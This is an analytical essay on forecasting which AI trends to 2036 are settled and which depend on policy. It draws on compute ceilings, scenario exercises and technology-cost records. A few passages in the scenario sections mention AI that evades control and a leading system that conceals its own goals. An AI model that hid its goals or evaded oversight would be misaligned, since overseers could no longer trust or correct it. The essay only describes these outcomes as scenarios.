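# Which AI trends are fixed over a decade and which depend on governance

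## What it means for an AI trend to be fixed or open to choice

Many AI forecasters estimate how AI systems, and the chips, money and rules behind them, will develop over about ten years, which now means roughly 2026 to 2036. They treat some developments as nearly settled and others as still open to decisions by governments or companies. They usually consider chip performance per dollar nearly settled and the legal limit on the size of training runs open.

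Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines chip performance per dollar as the number of calculations per second that a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU, the main type of chip for training AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the figure for AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The figure results from competition among chip designers, not from an official's decision, and the designers start work on each generation of chips years before they sell it.

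A training run is the computation that turns data into a working model. Its size is measured by *compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetical steps. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A legislature could cap the size of training runs by writing a FLOP limit into a statute. The cap would mostly affect *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, because they take the most compute.

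In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would halt work on systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train until a federal review process is running, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. In November the bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Governments have used compute thresholds before, but for milder purposes. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers above its threshold to report their work, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts, but allowed them to continue it.

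### Predictability and policy are separate questions

Governance here covers laws, export controls, permits, subsidies, treaties and AI companies' commitments, whether binding or voluntary. A trend is *effectively fixed* if its ten-year outcome would differ little across the policies that governments or companies have a real chance of adopting, and *contingent on governance* if the outcome would differ greatly depending on which of those policies they adopt.

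Neither definition depends on how well anyone can predict the trend. People often confuse being unpredictable with being open to choice, probably because both sound like the opposite of "settled". Conditional forecasts help to distinguish them. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome, ideally with a probability or a range, only for the case in which a stated event or policy occurs. One example is a forecast of the size of the largest training run in 2036 if Congress enacts a ceiling in 2028. The width of the range under a single policy shows how uncertain the outcome is, while the shift in the range from one policy to another shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of policy.

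| | Policy would move it little | Policy would move it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable once the policy is known** | Chip performance per dollar, worldwide | Whether a large data centre opens in a town that votes on banning one |
| **Hard to predict even then** | Consumer demand for AI companions | The largest training run of 2036 |

US communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to the count Landes cites. Once a community passes a ban, it is fairly easy to predict whether data centres will be built there, though this may have been hard to predict before the vote.

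Demand for AI companions is hard to predict. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and general intelligence will exist in the coming decades. He expects the number to depend less on the supply of compute than on what people want and how comfortable they feel with humanlike software, and his 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude. Such trends are better placed in a third class, those that depend on markets or discoveries. Strictly, the definition might count them as effectively fixed, since the policies under discussion would hardly move them, but that label would be very misleading when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

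Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, is the main candidate on the discovery side. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so researchers disagree widely even about the past. Governance still has some bearing on this trend. Barnett argues that a government wishing to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research, and he expects such restrictions to be hard to enforce and to verify abroad. The trend is therefore a borderline case, and a forecaster who thought research bans both likely and enforceable would class it as open to choice.

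### A formula for the share that depends on governance

Statistics offers a way to put a number on this. Let Y be the outcome in 2036 and G the policy in force. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|G)] + Var(E[Y|G])

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To use the formula, a forecaster writes down one forecast per policy, with a mean and a standard deviation. E[Var(Y|G)] is the average of the squared standard deviations, weighted by how likely each policy is. This is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew which policy would apply. Var(E[Y|G]) measures how far apart the means are, which is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the policy. Dividing this by the total variance gives the share of the uncertainty that depends on governance.

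The figures below are invented. They are standard deviations in log10 units, where 1.0 means a factor of ten and 0.05 means about 12%.

| | Spread within a policy | Spread between policies | Share due to governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given amount of chip performance | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0025 / 0.065 ≈ 4% |
| Largest training run | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.00 / 1.49 ≈ 67% |

The between-policy spread of 1.0 is plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for a hard ceiling on training runs: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. If those four were the only possibilities, all equally likely, and developers always trained up to the limit, the spread would be about 1.3.

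The absolute gap between policies matters as much as the percentage of variance that governance accounts for, because a high percentage can accompany a small effect. If a trend had a spread of 0.02 within each policy and 0.05 between policies, governance would account for 86% of the variance, but the choice of policy would typically shift the outcome by only about 12%.

Comparing conditional averages can also mislead. Governments may adopt a ceiling because AI has advanced alarmingly fast, and then the futures with a ceiling are also ones in which companies had already trained enormous models. A forecaster who only sorts imagined futures by policy could find little difference between them and wrongly conclude that ceilings do nothing. To judge whether a trend is open to choice, the forecaster must define E[Y|G] as the expected outcome if governments adopted the policy and everything before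 it stayed the same.

Splitting uncertainty in this way is well established in climate science. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took temperature predictions from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and treated the variation around it as the climate's own variability. They measured model uncertainty by the disagreement among models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty by the variance of the three scenario averages, which corresponds to Var(E[Y|G]). They assumed that the three sources of uncertainty don't interact, and they weighted the scenarios equally. Equal weights are harder to defend for AI, where one scenario may be current law and another a treaty that no government has proposed.

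### The verdict depends on which policies count

Two policies are enough to show how much the weights matter. Keep the invented within-policy spread of 0.7, and suppose that there will either be no ceiling or a ceiling that makes the largest training run a hundred times smaller on average. If the two are equally likely, the between-policy spread is exactly 1.0 and governance accounts for 67% of the variance, as in the table. If the ceiling has a 5% chance, the share drops to 28%. At 1% it is about 7%, and the largest training run starts to look like a settled matter. Nothing about chips or algorithms changed along the way. (A real ceiling would probably also narrow the spread beneath it, since developers would bunch up against the limit. The sums ignore this.)

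A policy's odds of passing can change quickly. In September 2026 the Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Six weeks later the Democrats won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House by Wiblin's count in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That is still short of the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and far short of the 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House needed to override a presidential veto. By early December there were three serious bills that would let the federal government block dangerous frontier models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A licensing law of that sort now seems to have a real chance of passing over the decade.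 A flat ceiling at 10^25 FLOP seems much less likely, at least while the president opposes binding rules, though any such estimate is a rough guess.

The choice of policies also matters for the supposedly settled trend in chip costs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes quotas on semiconductor production among the tools for a worldwide pause. Strict quotas would presumably raise prices and discourage investment in new generations of chips, so a forecaster who gave them a one-in-three chance could not call the trend effectively fixed. Few forecasters would put the chance that high. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, say the political will for it does not yet exist.

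### Direction, rate, timing and location

A single trend can be fixed in one respect and open in another. Hardly anyone doubts that chip performance per dollar will keep rising, but the rate is far less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which over ten years would compound to gains of about 22-fold and 159-fold. Most of that range probably has to do with engineering and markets. Governance has a clearer effect on what buyers in a particular country can get. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US export rules on China, and in Epoch AI's figures it delivers, on paper, about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, the chip Nvidia sold elsewhere at the time. So the worldwide trend can be close to fixed while the price a Chinese laboratory pays depends heavily on US policy.

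Data centres raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A town that votes one down stops it from being built there, but the vote reduces the number built nationally only if the developer doesn't find another town.

Companies acting alone have mostly changed the timing of AI development. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would barely show on a graph of training compute from 2026 to 2036 unless such delays became routine.

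Amodei has also proposed a rule aimed at the trend's rate. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. A single wait would only delay the trend, but if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, the wait would recur with every generation and slow the trend.

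### Why ten years is an awkward span

Companies plan data centres only a few years ahead, so today's budgets include hardly any of the spending that will determine compute in 2034. AI trends are also steep enough that small errors in a forecast grow large over a decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used in frontier training runs. At that rate, a decade would bring twenty more doublings and multiply compute by about a million. It is hard to say whether the trend will continue that long or must break first.

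Shiller puts the boundary at 2030. Writing in late 2025, he thought that current trends could probably be extended that far "without too much doubt", but that the future becomes increasingly unclear afterwards. He argues that five years leave little time for industrial plans to change and produce results, and that social norms move slowly. Each later period depends on the one before, so uncertainty about 2030 adds to uncertainty about 2035. He makes one large exception for artificial general intelligence, which might upset even the 2030 figures. But he thinks they would probably hold if it arrived in 2027, because power supplies and supply chains would still take time to expand. His argument is persuasive for physical things but weaker for rules, which can change within a year or two of an election.

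Ten years is still a useful horizon, partly because some present commitments bind for that long. New semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett notes, so the chips of 2036 will most likely come from methods that already exist in some form. Scenario planners call such things predetermined elements. A shorter period would also make more trends look fixed, because few laws could pass, take effect and change investments before it ended. The current president leaves office in January 2029, with most of the decade remaining, so more policies have a real chance by 2036 than in the present Congress.

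Policy can affect some AI trends within a decade. An enforced ceiling on the size of training runs, for example, would limit the largest one from the day it took effect. Climate policy takes longer to affect temperatures because the atmosphere and oceans respond slowly to emissions. Hawkins and Sutton found that their three emissions scenarios gave nearly identical temperatures for about the first 25 years, and that the choice of scenario became the largest source of uncertainty over much of the globe only late in the century.

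Some AI trends that governments can change now may later become fixed. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A compute ceiling is comparatively easy to enforce today because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. If chips spread widely, or if a small cluster becomes enough to train a dangerous model, the same law would achieve much less. The size of the largest training run could then depend on governance in 2026 but be effectively fixed by 2032 because nobody had acted in between.

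## Scenario analysis and the search for what is already settled

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell tried to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Pierre Wack, who ran the planning department's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, described their method in *Scenarios* (1985).

Wack defined predetermined elements as events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain over the upper Ganges. Anyone who hears about the rain and has some knowledge of the river can be sure that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, then three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares.

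The example works because the water arrives before anyone could build a dam. In a few days, people downstream can only get out of the way, but in ten years they could build substantial flood defenses. Anyone who calls an AI trend predetermined needs to identify the equivalent of the rain and show that its effects will arrive before any policy could change them.

Shell's French company first built scenarios from two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. It gave each question two answers and described the four combinations, but these were little help to managers. Wack called such sets first-generation scenarios, because they mostly quantify uncertainties that everyone can already see. But his team learned from working through them that some outcomes could not happen, and this proved more useful than the scenarios themselves.

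The team then studied the oil exporters one by one. Iran's reserves shrank quickly relative to its output in every scenario, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher production. Saudi Arabia had ample oil, but in most scenarios it would earn more than its government could usefully spend. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had a good reason to pump all the oil that importers expected to burn. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a disruption as certain. It had ruled out the only two developments it thought could delay one: the discovery of reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country that could absorb the revenue, or importing countries seizing control of the producers by military or political means.

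Once the direction was settled, the team could see what remained uncertain: when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would respond. Its 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, but it came in autumn 1973. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Wack held that managers have a right to know how uncertain their situation is, and they can't know this if settled and unsettled matters are listed together.

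Wack's predetermined element was a political decision, since he expected governments to choose to leave oil in the ground. He called it settled because he thought their interests left them no serious alternative. A trend that depends on government decisions can therefore be effectively fixed, provided that no other decision has a real chance. This condition is hard to meet, and Wack's success doesn't show how often planners judge it correctly. He was writing twelve years later about his own department's success, and he doesn't say how many supposedly predetermined events never happened.

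### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts with the uncertainties and identifies the constants last. The office, which advises ministers, developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it chose five critical uncertainties, factors that are both highly influential and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

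The office then tested each outcome against every other and struck out the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, a method foresight specialists call morphological analysis. This left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most likely. The office gives no probabilities, so an outcome's appearance in four of the five scenarios doesn't mean it has an 80% chance.

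In its June 2026 update, the office kept the uncertainties largely unchanged but separated labour displacement from adoption, bringing the total to six. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
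| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier | Many compete, and open-weight models are about as capable as closed ones |
| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control | AI acts as intended, though some malicious use continues |
| Adoption | People and firms use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and sectors | AI runs throughout the economy with considerable autonomy |
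| Labour displacement | AI mainly complements workers | AI mainly replaces them |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry causes fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but nations agree on shared standards |

Four of the new narratives are based on the 2023 set. The office added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities. The scores below are in the same order as the table above.

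| Scenario | Cap. | Dist. | Sec. | Adopt. | Labour | Coop. | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Limits on compute, data and model design slow progress, and AI adds little to growth |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, while cheap open-weight models spread and criminals exploit them |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, but people still oversee it, and allies share safety standards |
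| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI of similar ability displaces many workers, and two US companies dominate the market |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system conceals its own goals |

### Constants that were there from the start

In all five narratives, AI becomes more capable, people and businesses use it widely, and the United States and China keep competing. The office says such recurring themes reflect "underlying structural features". They look like Wack's predetermined elements, and a reader could easily take them for the exercise's main finding.

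However, all three are assumptions that the office made, with its experts, when it set the range of each scale. Even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The lowest adoption score still means widespread use, and the highest cooperation score still includes strategic competition and the militarisation of AI. Six scales with five scores each allow 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, and the three constants hold in every one, so the office would have found them whichever five scenarios it had picked.

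They may still be correct, but the case for them has to rest on the evidence behind the scales. For capability, that evidence is fairly strong. The office argues that even if research slowed sharply, companies could gain a lot by finding new ways to use the systems they already have. This resembles Wack's rain, because the models exist and most of their uses have yet to appear. By the office's figures, only about one UK firm in four used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. Adoption therefore seems to have room to grow, though the figures don't show how quickly it will.

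The evidence for continued rivalry is weaker. The office describes present tensions at length but, unlike Wack in his work on oil reserves, it doesn't give a specific reason why each government would act as it expects. It mostly extends the current situation to 2030, which is reasonable over four years but less safe over ten.

The office expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI, but this key finding doesn't hold in every scenario. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Here the scale did allow for the opposite outcome, and the experts considered it plausible enough to keep, so market concentration remains open in the scenarios even though the office expects it.

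The scenarios leave out some combinations. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The office says it generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, while accepting that legal, regulatory or cultural barriers could keep use low. None of the five narratives describes very capable AI that few people are allowed to use, although strict regulation might produce it. None describes a law slowing AI research either. In the two slow scenarios, the causes are technical limits, shortages and war.

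Assumptions can also come to seem settled as other people reuse them. When the UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its planning, it treated advanced AI as a given and used only the three scenarios with higher capability. That is sensible for a department testing itself against difficult conditions, but someone who read only its version could conclude that the government had ruled out a slowdown.

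### Leaving the government out

The office excluded UK government policy interventions from its scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against them. For example, a department considering a retraining scheme can ask whether it would work both in Augmented Growth, where unemployment stays stable, and in Transformation Economy, where unemployment reaches recession levels. If the scenarios already included a large retraining programme, officials could not tell what theirs would add.

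The exclusion covers only British government action. In Open Frontier, export controls restrict the supply of compute, and in Augmented Growth, the US government steers its AI companies. Augmented Growth also has safety standards shared by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. Britain could hardly share those standards without its government acting, so the office seems to have made an exception to its own rule.

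The office also makes a broader assumption, stated in an annex, that in all the scenarios neither regulation, nor large-scale redistribution, nor a public backlash has prevented the course of events it describes. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that regulation would fail to change AI's course, because the office assumed this from the start.

The office partly recognises this problem when it says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention. But it puts such intervention out of scope. The result is odd in the Transformation Economy scenario, where Britain has mass unemployment and large protests, and AI has become the decisive political issue, but the government has no response. This simplification may be acceptable up to 2030, but it is less so over a decade, because Britain will have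 held at least two more general elections by the end of 2036.

The office nonetheless concludes that outcomes are "contingent on governance, incentives and institutional capacity". The best support for this is a comparison of Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy. Both score 3 for capability, but the first scores much higher for cooperation and lower for displacement. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of governance because the two scenarios also differ in market concentration and adoption. The office also wrote both outcomes itself, so it has shown that two such worlds are conceivable, not that policy would turn one into the other.

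### Making a treaty one of the variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, included policy among the variables in *The future of AI*, which covers material up to April 2025 and has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed relevant to decisions and reasonably independent. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict AI development above some threshold.

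Nine such questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations, or 256 pairs that differ only in whether the agreement exists. Comparing the two worlds in each pair would be a good way to study how much depends on a treaty. CFG instead aimed to give policymakers a manageable set of stories. It discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten narratives, which eliminated most of the matched pairs.

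Its Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios are the closest remaining match. They follow the same path until 2027, and CFG starts both with the largest training run growing 3.25-fold a year. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident then slows that growth sharply. The effect of the agreement can't be separated from the shock of the incident, which might have made companies more cautious even without one.

CFG left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore can't infer how likely a future is from its absence from the set. CFG also declined to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, yet one of its main takeaways is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely and that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". That may be right, but it is CFG's prior judgement rather than a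 finding from the scenarios. One of its own endings, A Bright Winter, comes fairly close to business as usual: investment collapses, AI remains useful, and most people have time to adapt.

That ending belongs to the Plateau scenario, which contains a good example of a predetermined element. An economic downturn arrives, but the largest public models still pass 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 because companies had already funded the data centres and started building them. Within about a year, though, a lack of investment and a shortage of good training data are stopping companies from training ever-larger models.

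### Stories that turn on a decision

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario that splits into two branches depending on whether the leading American developer races ahead or slows down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises one branch as ending in human extinction and the other in an irreversible concentration of power. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in both branches, but in this story the developer's decision determines who or what ends up in control.

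AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, makes the date of superintelligence depend on policy too. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 through a verified agreement to ban runaway acceleration in AI research. The scenario in effect makes two conditional forecasts, 2030 without the agreement and 2040 with it, and attributes the ten-year difference to governance.

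That gap depends heavily on the first date. If superintelligence would not arrive before 2045 anyway, an agreement designed to delay it until 2040 might have no effect on when it arrives. The group also describes only one main scenario for each policy, so readers can't compare the ten-year gap with the range of possible dates under a single policy. Assigning probabilities to those dates requires other methods, such as surveys of experts.

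The group also says that the plan is a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it thinks the plan plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. The ten-year delay is therefore what governments might achieve if they followed the advice, partly in response to its publication. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objects that the plan seems to need political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader also thinks a US government that accepted this view would be more likely to take over the AI companies, and says the plan leaves this possibility out.

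Even with a successful agreement, the economy would roughly double every year under the new plan and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the article that summarises *AI 2027*. If the group is right, a large fall in employment is much closer to being fixed than the arrival of superintelligence. But this conclusion depends on the group's own model of how quickly AI and robots can replace workers, and the Government Office for Science considers it plausible that very few workers will be displaced by 2030.

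All three groups expect AI capabilities to keep rising, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it partly reflects the views of the same people. CFG consulted two members of the AI Futures Project and used the compute projections from *AI 2027* as one of its upper limits. Two of CFG's other advisers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised the Government Office for Science.

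Their disagreement about treaties is more informative. The Government Office for Science lists universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock, an event that planners don't expect. CFG devotes one of its five scenarios to an international agreement, and the AI Futures Project builds its whole plan around one. A forecaster who shares the office's view will therefore see growth in the largest training runs as much closer to settled than a forecaster who thinks a binding agreement has a serious chance by 2036.

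## How well past technology trends have predicted the next ten years

Scenario writers mostly assume that AI will keep improving, but their scenarios can't show how far to trust that assumption. Trend extrapolation, or forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change, is easier to check because many older technologies have price records long enough to compare a forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran this check on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals.

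They used hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year, estimated the trend from the latest six years of costs up to then, and forecast the cost in each later year of the record, up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts in total.

Their model of cost is a random walk with drift:

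y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, so a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y_t, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. n_t is the random shock in year t, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts by averaging the past yearly changes and projecting that average forward from the latest cost.

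Errors accumulate in this random walk model because each year starts from where the previous year ended. If a shortage raises the price of a chip by 20% in 2027, the 2028 price starts from that higher level, and the increase lasts until other shocks happen to cancel it. If prices always returned to a fixed trend line, the shortage would make no difference by 2036.

Over a horizon of τ years, the shocks add a variance of τK². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate counts τ times over τ years, which adds τ²K²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

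K²(τ + τ²/m)

When a forecast covers more years than the past data behind it, most of the expected squared error comes from uncertainty about the trend. Forecasters must also estimate K, usually from the same few years of data. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The factor is about 1.2 for 15 yearly changes and 2 for five.

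In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the real ones at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. However, Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, and their estimates from the individual price records averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for some other fault in the model, and they say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

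Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Few records were long enough to test beyond that. This is weak evidence that rates of improvement don't change often, because if they did, old data would mislead forecasters. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, but that finding is based on fewer technologies.

### A ten-year forecast from a short record

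As an illustration, suppose that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year and that the yearly noise K is 0.15, the value Farmer and Lafond measured for solar panels. The central forecast after ten years is then a improvement of 1.49^10, or about 54-fold.

About two outcomes in three should fall within one standard deviation of the central forecast. With 15 past yearly changes, one standard deviation is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/15) ≈ 0.61 in logarithms, or a factor of about 1.8, which gives a range of 29-fold to 100-fold. With five, it is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/5) ≈ 0.82, or a factor of about 2.3, and the range widens to between 24-fold and 123-fold.

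Those figures leave out both corrections, which matter much more when the record is short.

| One standard deviation at ten years, as a factor | 15 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.15, basic formula | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Noise 0.15, with the small-sample correction | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Noise 0.15, with that correction and θ = 0.63 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Noise 0.32, basic formula | 3.7 | 5.8 |

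The 4.5 is a rough estimate because the formula with carry-over is only approximate for short records. If it is accurate, the range widens to between 12-fold and about 240-fold.

The last row is there because 0.15 is probably too low for a technology that improves so fast. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's linear fit implies noise of about 0.32 at an improvement rate of 49% a year. The noise in their computer hardware series is similar, at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips.

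Many AI series are shorter than any in the table. Epoch AI's estimate for chips, for example, covers only 2023 to 2025. The small-sample correction has no finite value for three or fewer yearly changes, so a forecaster can't calculate error bars from a record that short and has to use a noise level estimated from other technologies. Monthly prices would improve the estimate of the noise, but the forecaster would still need more years of data to estimate the trend precisely, because the average change depends only on the first and last prices in the record.

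The direction of the trend is much more predictable than its rate. Even with noise of 0.32 and only five yearly changes, a decade without improvement would be more than two standard deviations from the central forecast. This holds only if AI chips behave like the technologies in the sample.

### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

Farmer and Lafond open with three energy technologies whose costs moved in very different ways. Their coal series tracks the price of fuel, the nuclear series tracks the cost of electricity from new US plants, and the solar series tracks the price of panels alone, so this is not a comparison of the full cost of electricity from each.

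Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-run trend. The prices of other fuels and more than a hundred minerals have been similarly flat. An input whose price doesn't fall limits how cheap the final product can become. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so that 40% would remain even if power stations were free. Electricity might eventually limit the fall in the cost of AI computation in the same way, however much chips improve. Coal's price never began a lasting decline, despite many changes of government and regulation over the 150 years.

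US nuclear power became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the price of both nuclear and coal power. So regulation may have helped to make the cost of a new technology rise, rather than just fall more slowly. But their data can't separate the effect of safety rules from other causes. Nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide, so American regulation alone is not enough to explain the trend.

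The design of nuclear plants, rather than their regulation, may explain why their costs did not fall quickly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that estimates how fast a technology will get cheaper from its complexity and its need for customisation. The method's cost ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped 83–100% with their actual past costs. On this view, nuclear plants were unlikely to get cheaper quickly whatever regulators did. AI chips are standardised factory products, so they resemble solar panels more than nuclear plants, though the data centres that house them may not.

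The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 it has dropped by about 10% a year. Many governments subsidised solar power during that time, but whether the subsidies caused the drop depends on why technology costs fall in general.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture in the 1930s, found instead that cost fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. In logarithms, with x_t for cumulative production, Wright's law is

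y_t − y_(t−1) = ω(x_t − x_(t−1)) + shock

where ω measures how strongly costs respond to experience. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out what separates the two ideas. Moore's law makes progress "inexorable", since it depends on time and not on anything people control. If that were literally true, falling costs would be effectively fixed. Under Wright's law, the trend is only as fixed as production is.

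Past forecasts barely distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using the random-walk approach. Wright's law again had only slightly smaller errors, even though they gave it the considerable advantage of using actual future production figures. Real forecasters would also have to predict production, which *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes as particularly hard for technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps.

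The results are so close because production tends to grow exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant r each year, Wright's law becomes

y_t − y_(t−1) = ωr + shock

which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.380 and r at 0.318. Their product is −0.1209, while the drift they measured directly from prices is −0.1213. Irregular production would separate the laws, but cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out booms and slumps. By their formula, if production grows by about 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of production itself.

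### What solar subsidies could have changed

Governments often justify subsidies for a young industry by arguing that extra demand will lower its costs as producers gain experience. If Wright's law is causal, solar subsidies made panels cheaper by increasing production, but if costs fall only with time, taxpayers paid for panels that would have become cheap anyway. The record of solar prices fits both explanations, because cumulative production grew quickly throughout and nobody can observe the same decades without subsidies.

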